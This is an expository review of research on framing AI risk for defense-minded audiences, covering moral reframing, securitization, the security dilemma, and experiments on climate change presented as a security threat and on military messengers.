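# Security and ethics arguments about AI risk for defense-minded audiences

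## Frames, audiences and how persuasion is measured

Advanced AI systems could do serious harm in two broad ways. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use them to cause harm, for example by attacking computer networks or building a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which the systems act outside effective human direction. Armed forces and defense ministries have a stake in both dangers because they buy and deploy AI and expect their rivals to use it. People who want officers, defense officials and hawkish voters to take AI risk seriously can present it as a threat to the nation, a moral wrong or a research finding. The choice may change how many listeners agree and what they want done. For example, some may conclude that the government should test dangerous models, while others may conclude that the country must outbuild China.

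Consider a single risk, an AI model that lets a person with little training break into the control systems of a power grid, and a single proposal, that the government test the most capable models before companies release them. An advocate might write (the wording is invented):

- In security terms: "A hostile state could use this model to black out American bases on the eve of a war. The government should test such models before release."
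- In ethical terms: "A company that releases this model gambles with the lives of hospital patients who never agreed to the bet. The government should test such models before release."
- In scientific terms: "In controlled trials this model found and exploited flaws in grid software, and most specialists expect the ability to grow. The government should test such models before release."

The security and ethics versions of the argument involve the same danger and the same request, but they differ in the victim, the culprit and the kind of proof a skeptical reader would ask for. Only the security version includes a foreign enemy, and a reader who takes that enemy seriously may think of remedies other than testing.

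Robert Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular view of the problem, its causes, its morality or its remedy (reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behavior, and small effects in the more realistic studies where frames competed. Defense officials routinely hear competing frames, so the small effects are probably the better guide to how they will respond.

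A source cue is information about who is speaking, for example a general, a scientist or a party leader. In the two survey experiments in *Who said what?*, a frame persuaded readers who shared the speaker's ideology and failed with those who did not, whatever the frame's content. Committed liberals and committed conservatives opposed a Ku Klux Klan rally for the sake of public safety as readily as they supported it for the sake of free speech. An experimenter who has a general deliver the security message and a professor deliver the science message therefore cannot tell whether a difference in response is due to the message or the speaker.

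### Moral reframing

One kind of framing complicates the contrast between security and ethics. In *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) describe how a speaker can argue for a position the audience would normally reject by appealing to moral values the audience already holds. They draw on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In American surveys, liberals put more weight on care and fairness, and conservatives put more on the other three. The technique works on both liberals and conservatives. For example, liberals who read that the military helps people overcome poverty and racial discrimination supported military spending more than liberals who read about patriotism and American dominance.

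Duty, loyalty and honor are moral values too, and they are central to military life. "An officer does not send troops out with a system that nobody has tested" describes both a danger and an obligation. One workable way to sort such messages is by their main reason. A message is a security frame if that reason is harm to the nation or its forces, and an ethics frame if it is what one person owes another, even when both serve in the same platoon. So when an "ethics" message fails with conservatives, it matters which moral values it appealed to. Feinberg and Willer expect conservatives to respond better to national pride than to loyalties wider than the nation, which would make appeals to common humanity less effective with them.

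The evidence for moral reframing is less settled than its reputation suggests. In 2019, Feinberg and Willer listed inconsistent results and suspected that weak messages explained some of them. Some later tests of environmental messages also failed. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* reports no narrowing of the political gap among 705 American adults, and FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a failed 2026 attempt to repeat a well-known study of patriotic appeals. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Red, blue, and morally alike*. Most of the liberals and conservatives in their three experiments had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's top value helped a little, but messages based on a wrong guess backfired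 among moderates and conservatives. Appealing to officers' loyalty and honor also relies on a guess about their values unless someone has asked them.

Moral arguments can make compromise harder. *Moral Gridlock?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, summarizes work in which Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues found moral and economic framing about equally persuasive, but moral framing could make people more resistant to compromise. This is a significant drawback for arms control, which is mostly compromise. Speakers can also feel uneasy about adapting a message to their audience's values. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) asked 249 American liberals to choose an environmental message for a conservative audience. About 73% chose the one in conservative terms because they thought it would work, but participants overall felt truer to themselves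 about the other message.

### Securitization and the security dilemma

Framing experiments measure individual opinions, but scholars of international relations have studied how a whole political community comes to treat an issue as an emergency. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of this process, called securitization, in 1998. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, in which the community comes to see "an existential threat to a valued referent object" (the thing in danger), which enables a call for "urgent and exceptional measures".

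Securitisation involves a speaker, a claim of threat, an audience and a measure that would previously have been unacceptable. The theorists call the claim a speech act because saying it is itself an action, like making a promise. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes their comparison with naming a ship. E-International Relations' *Does Security exist outside of the speech act?* explains that the speaker has only attempted securitisation until the audience accepts the threat as existential.

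Suppose a defense secretary tells Congress that AI endangers the country's survival, and Congress agrees. Congress could then give inspectors emergency access to every large AI laboratory, or exempt those laboratories from ordinary safety rules so they can build faster. Either would count as a successful securitization. Which measure Congress chooses depends largely on the threat the secretary described, because a rival with better AI calls for different measures than an AI system that nobody controls.

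Measures against a rival can also make a country less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the security dilemma as the situation in which many of the steps that a state takes for its own safety reduce the safety of others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could seize German trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built up its own fleet before the First World War, British ministers saw a weapon aimed at them. (Jervis thought they were right about that, and that they overlooked what their own fleet looked like from Berlin.)

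Jervis argues that the strongest driver of the security dilemma is each side's fear that the other will exploit its restraint by arming. Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may not match the facts. For example, American opponents of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that if the Soviets got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

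The wording of a message could matter a great deal here. Messages about how terrible it would be to come second in AI and messages about accidents that would hurt both countries if they raced are both security frames, but by Jervis's logic they have opposite effects. The first makes restraint seem more dangerous, while the second makes racing seem more dangerous.

Jervis also gives an example of how an analyst can argue himself into a race. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that if Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have wasted money but be no worse off militarily. He concluded that Britain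 should build. Nicholson never considered the case in which neither country built, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. People who see AI as an arms race reason in a similar way when they conclude that restraint is dangerous because the rival is racing and losing is intolerable.

### Who the audience is

A defense-minded audience can include military personnel, national-security officials and members of the public who favor military strength. Researchers have little data on officials and often study conservatives as a stand-in. This is unreliable because conservatism is a political identity rather than a view about military force. Hawkishness also has more than one part. War on the Rocks, a national-security website, proposes sorting Americans by how much they think the country should do to solve the world's problems and, separately, by how often they think it should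 use military force. A conservative who wants the country to stay out of foreign conflicts would not count as a hawk on either measure.

Officers differ from the public, though not always in the expected way. *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?* (Zwald and Berejikian, 2022) compared 470 active-duty officers with a representative sample of Americans. It partly confirmed the old picture of a conservative military mind in a liberal society, but also found important differences that did not fit it. Officers also disagree among themselves. *The moral foundations of restraint* (Bell, Gift and Monten, 2022) surveyed future officers in 12 Army training battalions. Democratic-leaning cadets generally gave more priority to protecting civilians in war than Republican-leaning cadets did, and part of that gap remained after their training.

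PsyPost describes a survey of 999 civilians and 200 veterans in which the veterans were more hawkish overall, but less so the more combat they had seen. The effect of combat would fit the common belief that soldiers are more cautious about war than politicians, but *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser, 2004) found that states under military rule were significantly more prone to start armed conflicts than states under civilian control. American officers' caution may therefore come partly from civilian control.

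Results from the public may not carry over to people in power. Joshua Kertzer's 2022 meta-analysis of experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens found that the two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, noted that only 28 treatments had significantly moved the public and only 30 had moved the elites. Two groups will look alike if neither responds to a message, so it is better to test the intended audience directly, as Hanson and Knuppe did in *Polarization versus professionalism*, with parallel experiments on the public and on mid-career officers about the use of troops at home.

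### How a framing experiment works

Researchers recruit a sample, and a computer randomly assigns each person to a group. The control group reads nothing or something unrelated, while each of the other groups reads one message. Then everyone answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in party, age and everything else, apart from small chance differences. If their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference, which researchers call the treatment effect. They can also calculate this effect for subgroups such as Republicans or veterans, ideally by asking people which subgroups they belong to before anyone reads a message.

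Sometimes a message moves people away from the position it supports, which researchers call a backlash effect. Matthew Eitel, a student at Indiana University, found one among Republicans who read about climate change as a national-security issue. More often the effect is small. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none of the ten raised donations.

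Here is an invented experiment on that scale. It has 9,000 participants, 3,000 in each group, and every figure in it is made up.

| Share who agree (invented) | Control | Security message | Ethics message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a serious danger | 50% | 54% | 53% |
| The government should test advanced models before release | 60% | 63% | 62% |
| The military should build up its AI forces faster | 40% | 44% | 40% |
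| The United States should negotiate limits on military AI with China | 48% | 46% | 50% |

Concern rises with either message. Support for testing rises 3 points with the security message and 2 with the ethics message. With groups of this size, chance alone will often produce gaps of up to about 2.5 points, so the ethics message's gain could be due to chance, as could the 1-point difference between the messages. These figures therefore don't show that the security message is better at winning support for testing.

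The security message also adds 4 points to support for a faster military build-up, while the ethics message adds none. On talks with China, neither message differs clearly from the control group, but the two messages differ clearly from each other. If the researchers had asked only about concern and testing, they would have reported a success for the security message and missed the added support for a build-up.

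Now suppose that 600 people in each group are hawks. Among them, the security message raises support for the build-up from 60% to 68%, and support for testing from 50% to 51%. This is weak evidence that hawks respond to talk of a threat by favoring weapons over testing. With 600 people per group, the margin of error on each rise is about 5.5 points, so the rise of 8 is probably real, but we can conclude very little from the rise of 1. Hawks also moved further toward a build-up than everyone else did (8 points against 3), but that difference is within the margin for the comparison, which is about 6 points. Published claims about subgroups often need this kind of check.

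Averages can also hide movement in both directions. A gain of 3 points could mean that 3 people in 100 were persuaded, or that 7 were persuaded and 4 moved the other way. The figures also don't show whether the same people want both testing and a build-up. Someone who sees testing as the way to get reliable weapons could favor both, but would have to choose if testing delayed the build-up. A question that poses this tradeoff, such as whether the government should require tests even if they delay new military systems, is closer to the choice a defense official faces.

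## Climate change as a security threat: experiments on the message

In 2014 the US Department of Defense called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that it worsens problems the military already faces. People who wanted Republicans to support climate policy thought a security message might reach those who ignore environmental ones, because Republicans tend to trust the military. *Speaking through security or health*, an Indiana University thesis by Eitel, cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 92% of Republicans expressed confidence in the military, compared with 73% of Democrats. Researchers have tested security messages less than their popularity would suggest. Eitel also cites a 2020 review of 281 studies of climate framing, of which only 18 included a national-security frame.

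### Security, health and human rights

An early test of the security message, run in December 2010, was discouraging. Teresa Myers and colleagues had 1,127 Americans each read one of three news articles about climate change, one stressing the environment, one public health and one national security. Each article described both the risks of climate change and the benefits of acting. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry. *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016) reports that the health article produced the most hope and the least anger, while the security article produced the least hope and the most anger.

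The anger was strongest among people who already doubted or dismissed climate change, a group that leans conservative. The two sentences that angered them most were both about security. One reported that a Pentagon review had called global warming a key issue, and the other called limits on warming a "win-win" for the climate and the nation's safety. Perhaps these readers felt that a cause they cared about was being used to promote one they didn't. But the experiment measured feelings about sentences, so it doesn't show whether the anger changed anyone's mind about policy.

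Eitel adapted the health and security articles eleven years later to test their effect on support for climate policies. He recruited 1,155 Americans in October and November 2021 and dropped 75 who failed an attention check, which left 1,080. (His summary on an Indiana University blog gives 1,115, which is probably a slip.) Participants read either an article or nothing, then rated nine policies from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support). The table gives the difference in average support between people who read each article and people who read nothing.

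| Party | Security article | Health article |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +0.21 (p = 0.004) | +0.12 (p = 0.093) |
| Independents | +0.17 (p = 0.066) | +0.03 (p = 0.776) |
| Republicans | −0.22 (p = 0.077) | −0.28 (p = 0.017) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the article had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. For the Republican drop after the security article, it is above 0.05. Eitel's figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.46 to a rise of 0.02, so the experiment's well-known backlash may not be real. The evidence that the parties diverged is much stronger, since Democrats and Republicans moved 0.43 points apart, about three times the standard error of that gap. The security article therefore seems to have polarized its readers, but it is unclear how much of this came from Republicans moving down. Republicans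 also did not respond measurably better to security than to health (p = 0.63).

Republicans' support depended more on the policy than on what they had read. Across all three groups, their support averaged 0.65 for moving military bases out of flood-prone areas and 0.02 for a carbon-free power supply, a difference about three times the security article's apparent effect. Republicans who had read nothing supported moving the bases about as much as Democrats did, but those who had read an article, and so knew that climate change was the reason for the move, supported it less than Democrats did.

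Neither experiment included an ethics frame. Singh and Swanson, in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, came closer in 2015, with 1,053 usable answers from Americans recruited on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Their participants read nothing or one of three paragraphs:

- The security paragraph, from the Department of Defense, warned of instability, disease and disputes over refugees, and said that the armed forces must prepare.
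- The human-rights paragraph, from the UN refugee agency, said that disasters had displaced 22 million people in 2013 and that climate change would bring more poverty and displacement.
- The environmental paragraph, from the National Academy of Sciences, described the evidence that the Earth is warming.

Only half of the readers saw the source named. All readers then rated the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10 and ranked it among six global issues, including terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons.

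None of the paragraphs raised the average rating, which was 7.14 among people who read nothing. Republicans who saw a paragraph with its source rated climate policy roughly 1.5 to 2 points lower than Republicans who read nothing. The drop occurred with all three paragraphs and was largest with the scientific one. Democrats responded best to the human-rights paragraph with its source, which moved climate change up almost a full place in their ranking. The Republicans' ranking did not change detectably. Singh and Swanson concluded that there was little evidence the content of the frames mattered.

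That conclusion is stronger than their materials allow, because the security and human-rights paragraphs were so similar. Both mentioned poverty, scarce water and conflict. The human-rights paragraph didn't mention anyone's rights, say who was responsible or claim that the reader owed the victims anything. Many people would take its description of suffering as a moral appeal, but the appeal was mild. The security paragraph said the Defense Department would adapt to a changing climate, so a reader could agree with all of it and still see no need to cut emissions.

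The groups were also small, at about 150 people each. If a quarter of each group were Republicans, each Republican average was based on fewer than 40 people.

### Which threat the message describes

Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, suspected that earlier results were disappointing because researchers had mixed together security claims that have little in common. They separated the security frame into three types and tested each in a survey experiment: global instability, such as a drought that starts a war abroad; localized threats, such as a flooded naval base; and energy security, such as dependence on foreign oil.

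The energy dependence argument had the strongest effect, raising Republicans' scores and lowering Democrats' on both of the outcomes that Gainous and Merry measured. The Republican gain makes sense, because someone who doubts climate science can still dislike buying oil from hostile governments. The Democratic drop is harder to explain. Perhaps Democrats heard the argument as nationalism, or as a way to avoid talking about the climate.

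In other experiments, energy-security messages raised support for only some policies. McCright and colleagues describe a 2011 British experiment by Matthew Lockwood, who compared messages about energy security and climate change. The energy-security message raised support for expanding renewable energy but made no difference to support for energy-efficiency rules or for helping developing countries cut emissions and adapt. In a 2018 experiment that Eitel cites, Feldman and Hart also found that energy-security messages could raise support, depending on the reader's party and the policy.

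We would expect this if people support whatever fixes the problem they have just read about. Wind farms reduce dependence on foreign fuel, while aid to Bangladesh doesn't. But drilling for oil at home also reduces that dependence, which is a problem for climate advocates. An experimenter who asks only about wind and solar power will count everyone who comes to support them as a success, including people who would be just as happy with new oil wells. Planetary Security Initiative (2023) argues more generally that different ways of linking climate to security lead people to endorse different practices and give legitimacy to different institutions.

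### When someone argues back

In most of these experiments, people read one message with no opposing argument. McCright and colleagues tested the effect of adding one. In early 2014 they recruited 1,591 Americans on MTurk and gave each person one of ten invented news articles. Every article began by briefly stating that many scientists and policymakers were urging cuts in greenhouse gases. Some then added about 300 words on why cuts would be good for the economy, national security, public health or the care of God's creation. Half of the articles ended with a 142-word summary of the usual arguments against climate science.

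People who read the security argument rated the effect of emissions cuts on national security one point higher, on a scale of 1 to 7, than people who read only the opening statement. When the denial text followed, the gain shrank to 0.66 points. The security argument had no detectable effect on belief in climate change, awareness of its consequences or support for cutting emissions. Eitel's thesis reports that Republican support for emissions cuts rose in this experiment, but the rise was in the belief that cuts help national security, and it was across the whole sample. Of the four arguments, only the economic one raised support for cuts.

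This experiment also has some of the best evidence about people with military ties. Nearly half of the participants had served or had an immediate family member who had. They responded much like everyone else, accepting that cuts would help security even after reading the denial text. That is encouraging for making security arguments to military audiences, but accepting this claim is only the first step, and senior officers may respond differently from a group that includes service members' relatives.

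The denial text was less than half as long as the arguments it answered, but it had more effect. It lowered belief in climate change, trust in climate science, awareness of consequences and support for emissions cuts. The effect depended on readers' politics. The researchers' model implies that support for cuts fell by about 0.64 points on a 7-point scale among extremely conservative readers and practically not at all among extremely liberal ones. McCright and colleagues also cite a clean energy experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen in which opposing messages undermined the favorable ones.

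Advocates can try to answer the objection before their opponents raise it. In the 2026 test of ten much-cited climate messages by Voelkel and colleagues, one of the most successful stressed the scientific consensus and warned readers about fake debates meant to undermine it. A security message could include a similar warning. For example, a general who expects critics to call AI risk science fiction could first explain why some people say that.

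### Appeals to conservative values

If environmental messages put conservatives off by appealing to liberal values, moral reframing should help. In 2013 Feinberg and Willer found that most of the environmental messages they examined were about care and harm. They wrote an alternative message about purity, which described pollution of the places where people live as disgusting. Conservatives who read it expressed more support for environmental laws and more belief in global warming than conservatives who read a message about protecting habitats from harm. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* describes this work and several later studies, including a Turkish one that found a similar effect.

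Christopher Wolsko and colleagues tested a patriotic message closer to the language of military service. Their 2016 message asked readers to "take pride in the American tradition of performing one's civic duty". Compared with a message about reducing harm, it narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in climate attitudes, intentions to conserve and donations. A 2026 attempt to replicate the study failed.

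Most of these experiments compared a message built on conservative values with one built on care and fairness. If conservatives score higher after the first message, either it attracted them or the second one put them off. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* avoided this ambiguity by comparing messages about loyalty, authority and purity with an ordinary environmental message. Its messages failed to persuade conservatives, although the wording was clear enough that about two-thirds of readers in a pilot study correctly identified which value each message appealed to.

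Hurst and Stern's 2020 message combined a moral appeal with a security threat, saying of foreign oil that "dependence on these corrupt regimes threatens our values". It won more support from conservatives for moving away from fossil fuels than a message about toxic pollution did, but it had little effect on their intentions to act. The message also drew on several other moral themes and on economic liberty, so the security threat may not explain the added support.

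Evidence is also mixed for system-sanctioned change, an approach that presents a reform as a way to protect the existing order. In 2010 Irina Feygina and colleagues ran an experiment with 41 New York University students, telling some of them that being pro-environmental protects "the American way of life" and that conserving natural resources is patriotic. They reported that this message removed the usual link between defending the status quo and rejecting environmentalism. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* (Kim, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 567 American adults and found an effect on signing petitions but not on intentions. Among people who strongly defended the status quo, about 49% signed most of the petitions after the patriotic message, against 34% without it. In some of the further checks, that gap held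 only among people with extremely strong views.

A much larger trial covered 63 countries. The message for Americans, reproduced in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, described floods and wildfires that threatened millions of Americans and included an appeal to protect the environment "so that the United States remains the United States." This is a security frame because its main argument is harm to the nation, although it mentions no soldiers or foreign enemies. Kim and colleagues report that, across all countries, such messages raised belief in climate change by 0.85%, support for climate policy by 0.74% and willingness to share climate information by 5.81%. They did not increase the effort people put into a task that paid for planting trees.

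Researchers disagree about what this meant for conservatives. Mason, Vlasceanu and Jost (2024), in *Effects of System-Sanctioned Framing on Climate Awareness and Environmental Action*, studied patriotic appeals in the United States and other countries. In its summary of the paper, the British Psychological Society suggests that such appeals might persuade both liberals and conservatives. It also reports Mason and colleagues' explanation that Americans responded more strongly because they distrust climate claims more, which leaves more room for their views to change. But Kim and colleagues cite another analysis of the 63-country data, in which the message raised belief among conservatives but did not raise their support for policy, and reduced their tree-planting effort. Both could be true if American conservatives respond differently from conservatives elsewhere.

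The ten-message test also included appeals to purity and to the American way of life. According to a published summary by Voelkel and colleagues, the way-of-life message raised intentions to act politically the most, by 3.7 points, and the purity message raised concern the most, by 2.5 points.

Voelkel and colleagues found that the persuasiveness of these messages varied little across party lines, although in theory they should have worked mainly on conservatives. Only 12 of 90 tests for a difference between parties were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce four or five. The messages may therefore be worth using, though apparently not because they match conservative values.

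### Why the results conflict

The results conflict partly because the studies used different comparisons. The control groups in Eitel's study and in Singh and Swanson's read nothing, while Myers and colleagues compared three articles with one another. When Republicans score lower after a security message than after no message, the cause may be the reminder of climate change rather than what the message said about security. Republicans also scored lower after the health, human-rights and environmental messages, which supports this explanation. An advocate who has decided to raise the subject needs to know which message works best, and comparing a message with no message doesn't show that.

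The year of an experiment matters too. McCright and colleagues note that the partisan divide over climate change had been growing before their 2014 experiment. People who have already taken a side may hear any climate message as coming from the other side. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the security article already angered doubters in 2010.

The health frame changed more. In 2010 it caused the least anger of the three, even among people who dismissed climate change, but in 2021 Republican support fell furthest after the health article. The coronavirus pandemic had come in between, and 45% of the Republicans in Eitel's sample had little or no confidence in public-health officials, compared with 17% of the Democrats. Eitel suspects that this explains the result. *Their Economy and Our Health* (Chu and Yang, 2020) found that a health frame divided liberals and conservatives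 more than an economic one did, which may have been an earlier sign of trouble. If Eitel is right, a frame can stop working when the institution associated with it becomes partisan, and this could happen to the military too.

Comparisons between parties can also mislead because their members differ in other traits, such as age. Suppose a security message irritates older people, and the Republicans in the sample are older than the Democrats. An analysis that looks only at party will then show a Republican backlash, even if party has nothing to do with it. Random assignment of messages doesn't solve this, because researchers can't randomly assign party membership. Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, reanalyzed ten studies that reported different effects by party. Once they allowed for other traits that could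 change how people respond, the differences often did not hold up.

Finally, studies measured different outcomes, and messages change some outcomes more than others. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports that, among 10,527 people, a message about scientific agreement substantially corrected mistaken beliefs about what scientists think, by nearly half a standard deviation, but only slightly increased people's own belief in climate change. The security argument in McCright and colleagues' experiment similarly changed the belief its text addressed most directly and little else. Behavior is even further removed from what a message says, and researchers rarely observe it. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review of health messages, covers 24 studies with behavioral outcomes, of which only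 10 measured what people actually did.

Reading a message once is a weak treatment. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* reports that Jan Voelkel compares such messages to a session of physical therapy, which can show what would have to change but doesn't fix the problem. Officials who hear the same argument in briefings for years might respond more than these experiments suggest, or they might get tired of it.

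### Security against ethics

These experiments don't show that security arguments in general persuade Republicans better than ethical ones. In Singh and Swanson's experiment, the only one to compare the two directly, Republicans reacted about equally badly to both. The best evidence for security arguments concerns dependence on foreign energy. In Gainous and Merry's experiment, that argument raised scores among Republicans but lowered them among Democrats. It was also part of a message that outperformed an appeal about pollution in Hurst and Stern's experiment, but that message mixed security with moral appeals. The evidence for ethical arguments is no better. Democrats liked the human-rights message, but conservatives' supposed preference for appeals to loyalty and purity has become harder to find as samples have grown.

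Eitel could easily have missed a difference between the two kinds of message. If a security message won 3 percentage points more support among Republicans than an ethics message, that would be a large advantage by the standards of the ten-message test. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a simple yes-or-no question, researchers would need about 4,400 Republicans reading each message, but Eitel had about 125. Measuring opinions before and after the message would reduce the number needed, but probably not to near 125.

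Singh and Swanson, McCright and colleagues, and Eitel all tested whether security messages changed support for climate policy or belief in its importance. None of them reported whether the messages made readers want a bigger military or see other countries as more hostile. Even a much larger experiment would have to measure those effects to be useful to someone worried about arms races.

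## The armed forces as speaker and audience on climate

Teresa Myers and colleagues' 2010 security article angered people who doubted climate change. According to *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019), Myers's team suspected that these readers resented the researchers for making claims about national security. A general might be better received, partly because people often find a warning more credible when it comes from an unexpected source. Several teams have tested this by attributing the same climate message to different speakers.

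### Generals, soldiers and scientists

In July 2018 Bolsen and colleagues recruited 1,850 Americans on MTurk and had each read a short appeal for energy efficiency and renewable energy. The security version warned of migration and of conflicts over land and water that could lead to war. The environmental version warned of coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires. The researchers attributed each version to military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or no named source, so about 185 people read each of the ten combinations. They compared the appeals from each named source with the same appeal without one, so their results show the effect of naming a source but not whether the appeal itself works.

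Military leaders made readers more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security, whether they made the environmental appeal (p = 0.01) or the security appeal (p = 0.04). Readers apparently took the leaders' concern itself as a sign of a military problem. But military leaders making the security appeal had no detectable effect on support for renewable-energy laws or on belief that climate change is happening.

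The subject of the appeal mattered more when the source was climate scientists. Naming them did not help the environmental appeal, and it hurt the security appeal. People who read the security appeal attributed to scientists were less supportive of renewable-energy laws, and less sure that climate change was happening, than people who read the same words with no named source. This fits Myers's suspicion that readers don't want scientists to lecture them about defense.

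Party leaders had effects that military leaders did not. When Republican leaders delivered the security appeal, readers became less likely to call human-caused climate change a hoax (p = 0.02), and support for renewable-energy laws may have risen (p = 0.08). When Democratic leaders delivered it, readers became less sure that climate change was happening (p = 0.03). The experiment allows 56 such comparisons (eight named combinations times seven questions), and about three would fall below 0.05 by chance alone. Bolsen and colleagues describe nine in the full sample, so the speaker probably did matter, but any single result could be due to chance.

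The strategy is meant to reach Republicans, but the results for them are less encouraging. Bolsen and colleagues report that military leaders raised concern about security among Democrats, but they mention no such effect among Republicans, who responded mainly to the leaders of the two parties.

Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021), in *A call to arms for climate change?*, tested an ordinary soldier, rather than a general, as a messenger on climate change. They reasoned that a soldier would seem less political, because both parties have used retired senior officers as campaign spokespeople. In May 2019 they had 1,702 American adults each read one of five short articles. Four were invented opinion pieces about climate change, attributed either to a climate scientist writing in *Scientific American* or to a soldier with ten years in the Army writing in *The Military Times*. For each supposed author,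 one piece focused on the environment and the other on national security. The fifth article, read by the control group, was about the history of baseball.

The table shows what Motta and colleagues' statistical model predicts for the most conservative readers. They published the percentages in the first and last rows, and the others follow from their published coefficients.

| Article | Believe humans are causing climate change | Consider it very or extremely dangerous |
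|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 16% | 19% |
| Scientist on the environment | 32% | 23% |
| Scientist on security | 37% | 27% |
| Soldier on the environment | 31% | 19% |
| Soldier on security | 38% | 31% |

Motta and colleagues emphasize the contrast between the first and last rows, where belief in human-caused climate change more than doubles, and conclude that soldiers can persuade conservatives by talking about security. But the scientist who wrote about security did almost as well. Switching from the scientist to the soldier added only 1 point to belief and 4 points to concern, and chance could easily explain both differences. The soldier's coefficient for belief is 0.44 higher than the scientist's, with a standard error of roughly 0.7. The experiment gives some evidence that a soldier's article about security is more persuasive than an article about baseball, but very little evidence that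 the author needs to be a soldier.

None of the articles changed conservatives' support for climate policy. Motta and colleagues measured that support with questions about power-plant emissions, an international agreement, tax incentives for companies and fuel standards for cars. They note that the articles recommended no policy, and suggest that conservatives might have responded to a proposal closer to the military's needs. Both explanations are plausible, and the second is consistent with Eitel's experiment, in which Republicans supported moving flood-prone bases.

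Advocates have claimed more than this study can support. In *New Research Shows Importance of Military Personnel Communicating the Risks*, published on the Center for Climate and Security's website, Kodack (2020) wrote that enlisted personnel can be even more persuasive than senior leaders. Motta and colleagues' experiment included no senior leader, so it could not have shown this.

A smaller experiment is less favorable to soldiers. In *The Conservative Case for Climate Change Belief*, an undergraduate thesis at Mississippi State University, Brown (2020) tested 414 people who had denied that humans are changing the climate. Some read a message about security from a soldier or a professor of national security studies. Others read about immigration from a border patrol agent or a professor of migration studies, or about climate science from a schoolteacher or a professor of climatology. A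 control group read nothing. On average, people with practical jobs raised concern more than professors did (p = 0.048), but the soldier contributed little to that result. On a scale of 0 to 10, concern was 0.19 points higher after the soldier's message than after the security professor's, compared with differences of about a point for the border agent and the schoolteacher. With fewer than 60 readers per message, even a one-point difference between two messages is uncertain.

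### What people will believe a soldier about

In an experiment reported in *Do Source cues or frames matter?*, Payne, Gainous and Merry (2021) compared climate messages from the US military with messages from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has the main responsibility for federal climate policy. They also varied whether the message described a threat to national security or to the economy. Both Republicans and Democrats generally believed less strongly that humans cause climate change when the message came from the military. The researchers concluded that appeals to Republicans need neutral, nonpartisan sources. The EPA is a surprising example of such a source, since Republican politicians have attacked it for decades.

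The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different beliefs. Payne and colleagues asked whether humans cause climate change. A reader may trust a general's judgment about which bases are in danger and still think the EPA knows more about carbon dioxide. Bolsen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the military leaders in their study changed beliefs about national security and little else. Motta and colleagues did find more belief in human causes among people who read the soldier's article on security, but they found nearly the same increase among people who read the scientist's article on security.

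The comparison groups also differed. Motta and colleagues compared climate articles with baseball articles, Bolsen and colleagues compared a named speaker with an unnamed one, and Payne and colleagues compared two government institutions. A military speaker could raise belief compared with a baseball article, add nothing compared with an unsigned climate article, and persuade less than the EPA, and all three results would be correct. Because a weak messenger can still be better than no climate message, the different comparisons may also explain why scientists lowered support in Bolsen and colleagues' study but a scientist did well in Motta and colleagues' study.

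The speaker's rank could matter too. The speakers were military leaders in one experiment, a soldier in another and the institution as a whole in a third. None of these studies compared the same message from a general and a sergeant, so advocates have little basis for choosing between them, except that a general's support is harder to get and newspapers are more likely to report it.

*Institutional Cue-Giving and Persuasion* describes another approach, in which nobody in uniform makes the argument. The researchers told some of a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans about the strategic importance the military attaches to climate change, to see whether they would become more concerned and more willing to spend money on the environment. Most people would learn the military's views in a similar way, through news about a strategy document. The researchers expected the approach to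 work, especially because the military's position is surprising, but their expectation is not evidence that it did.

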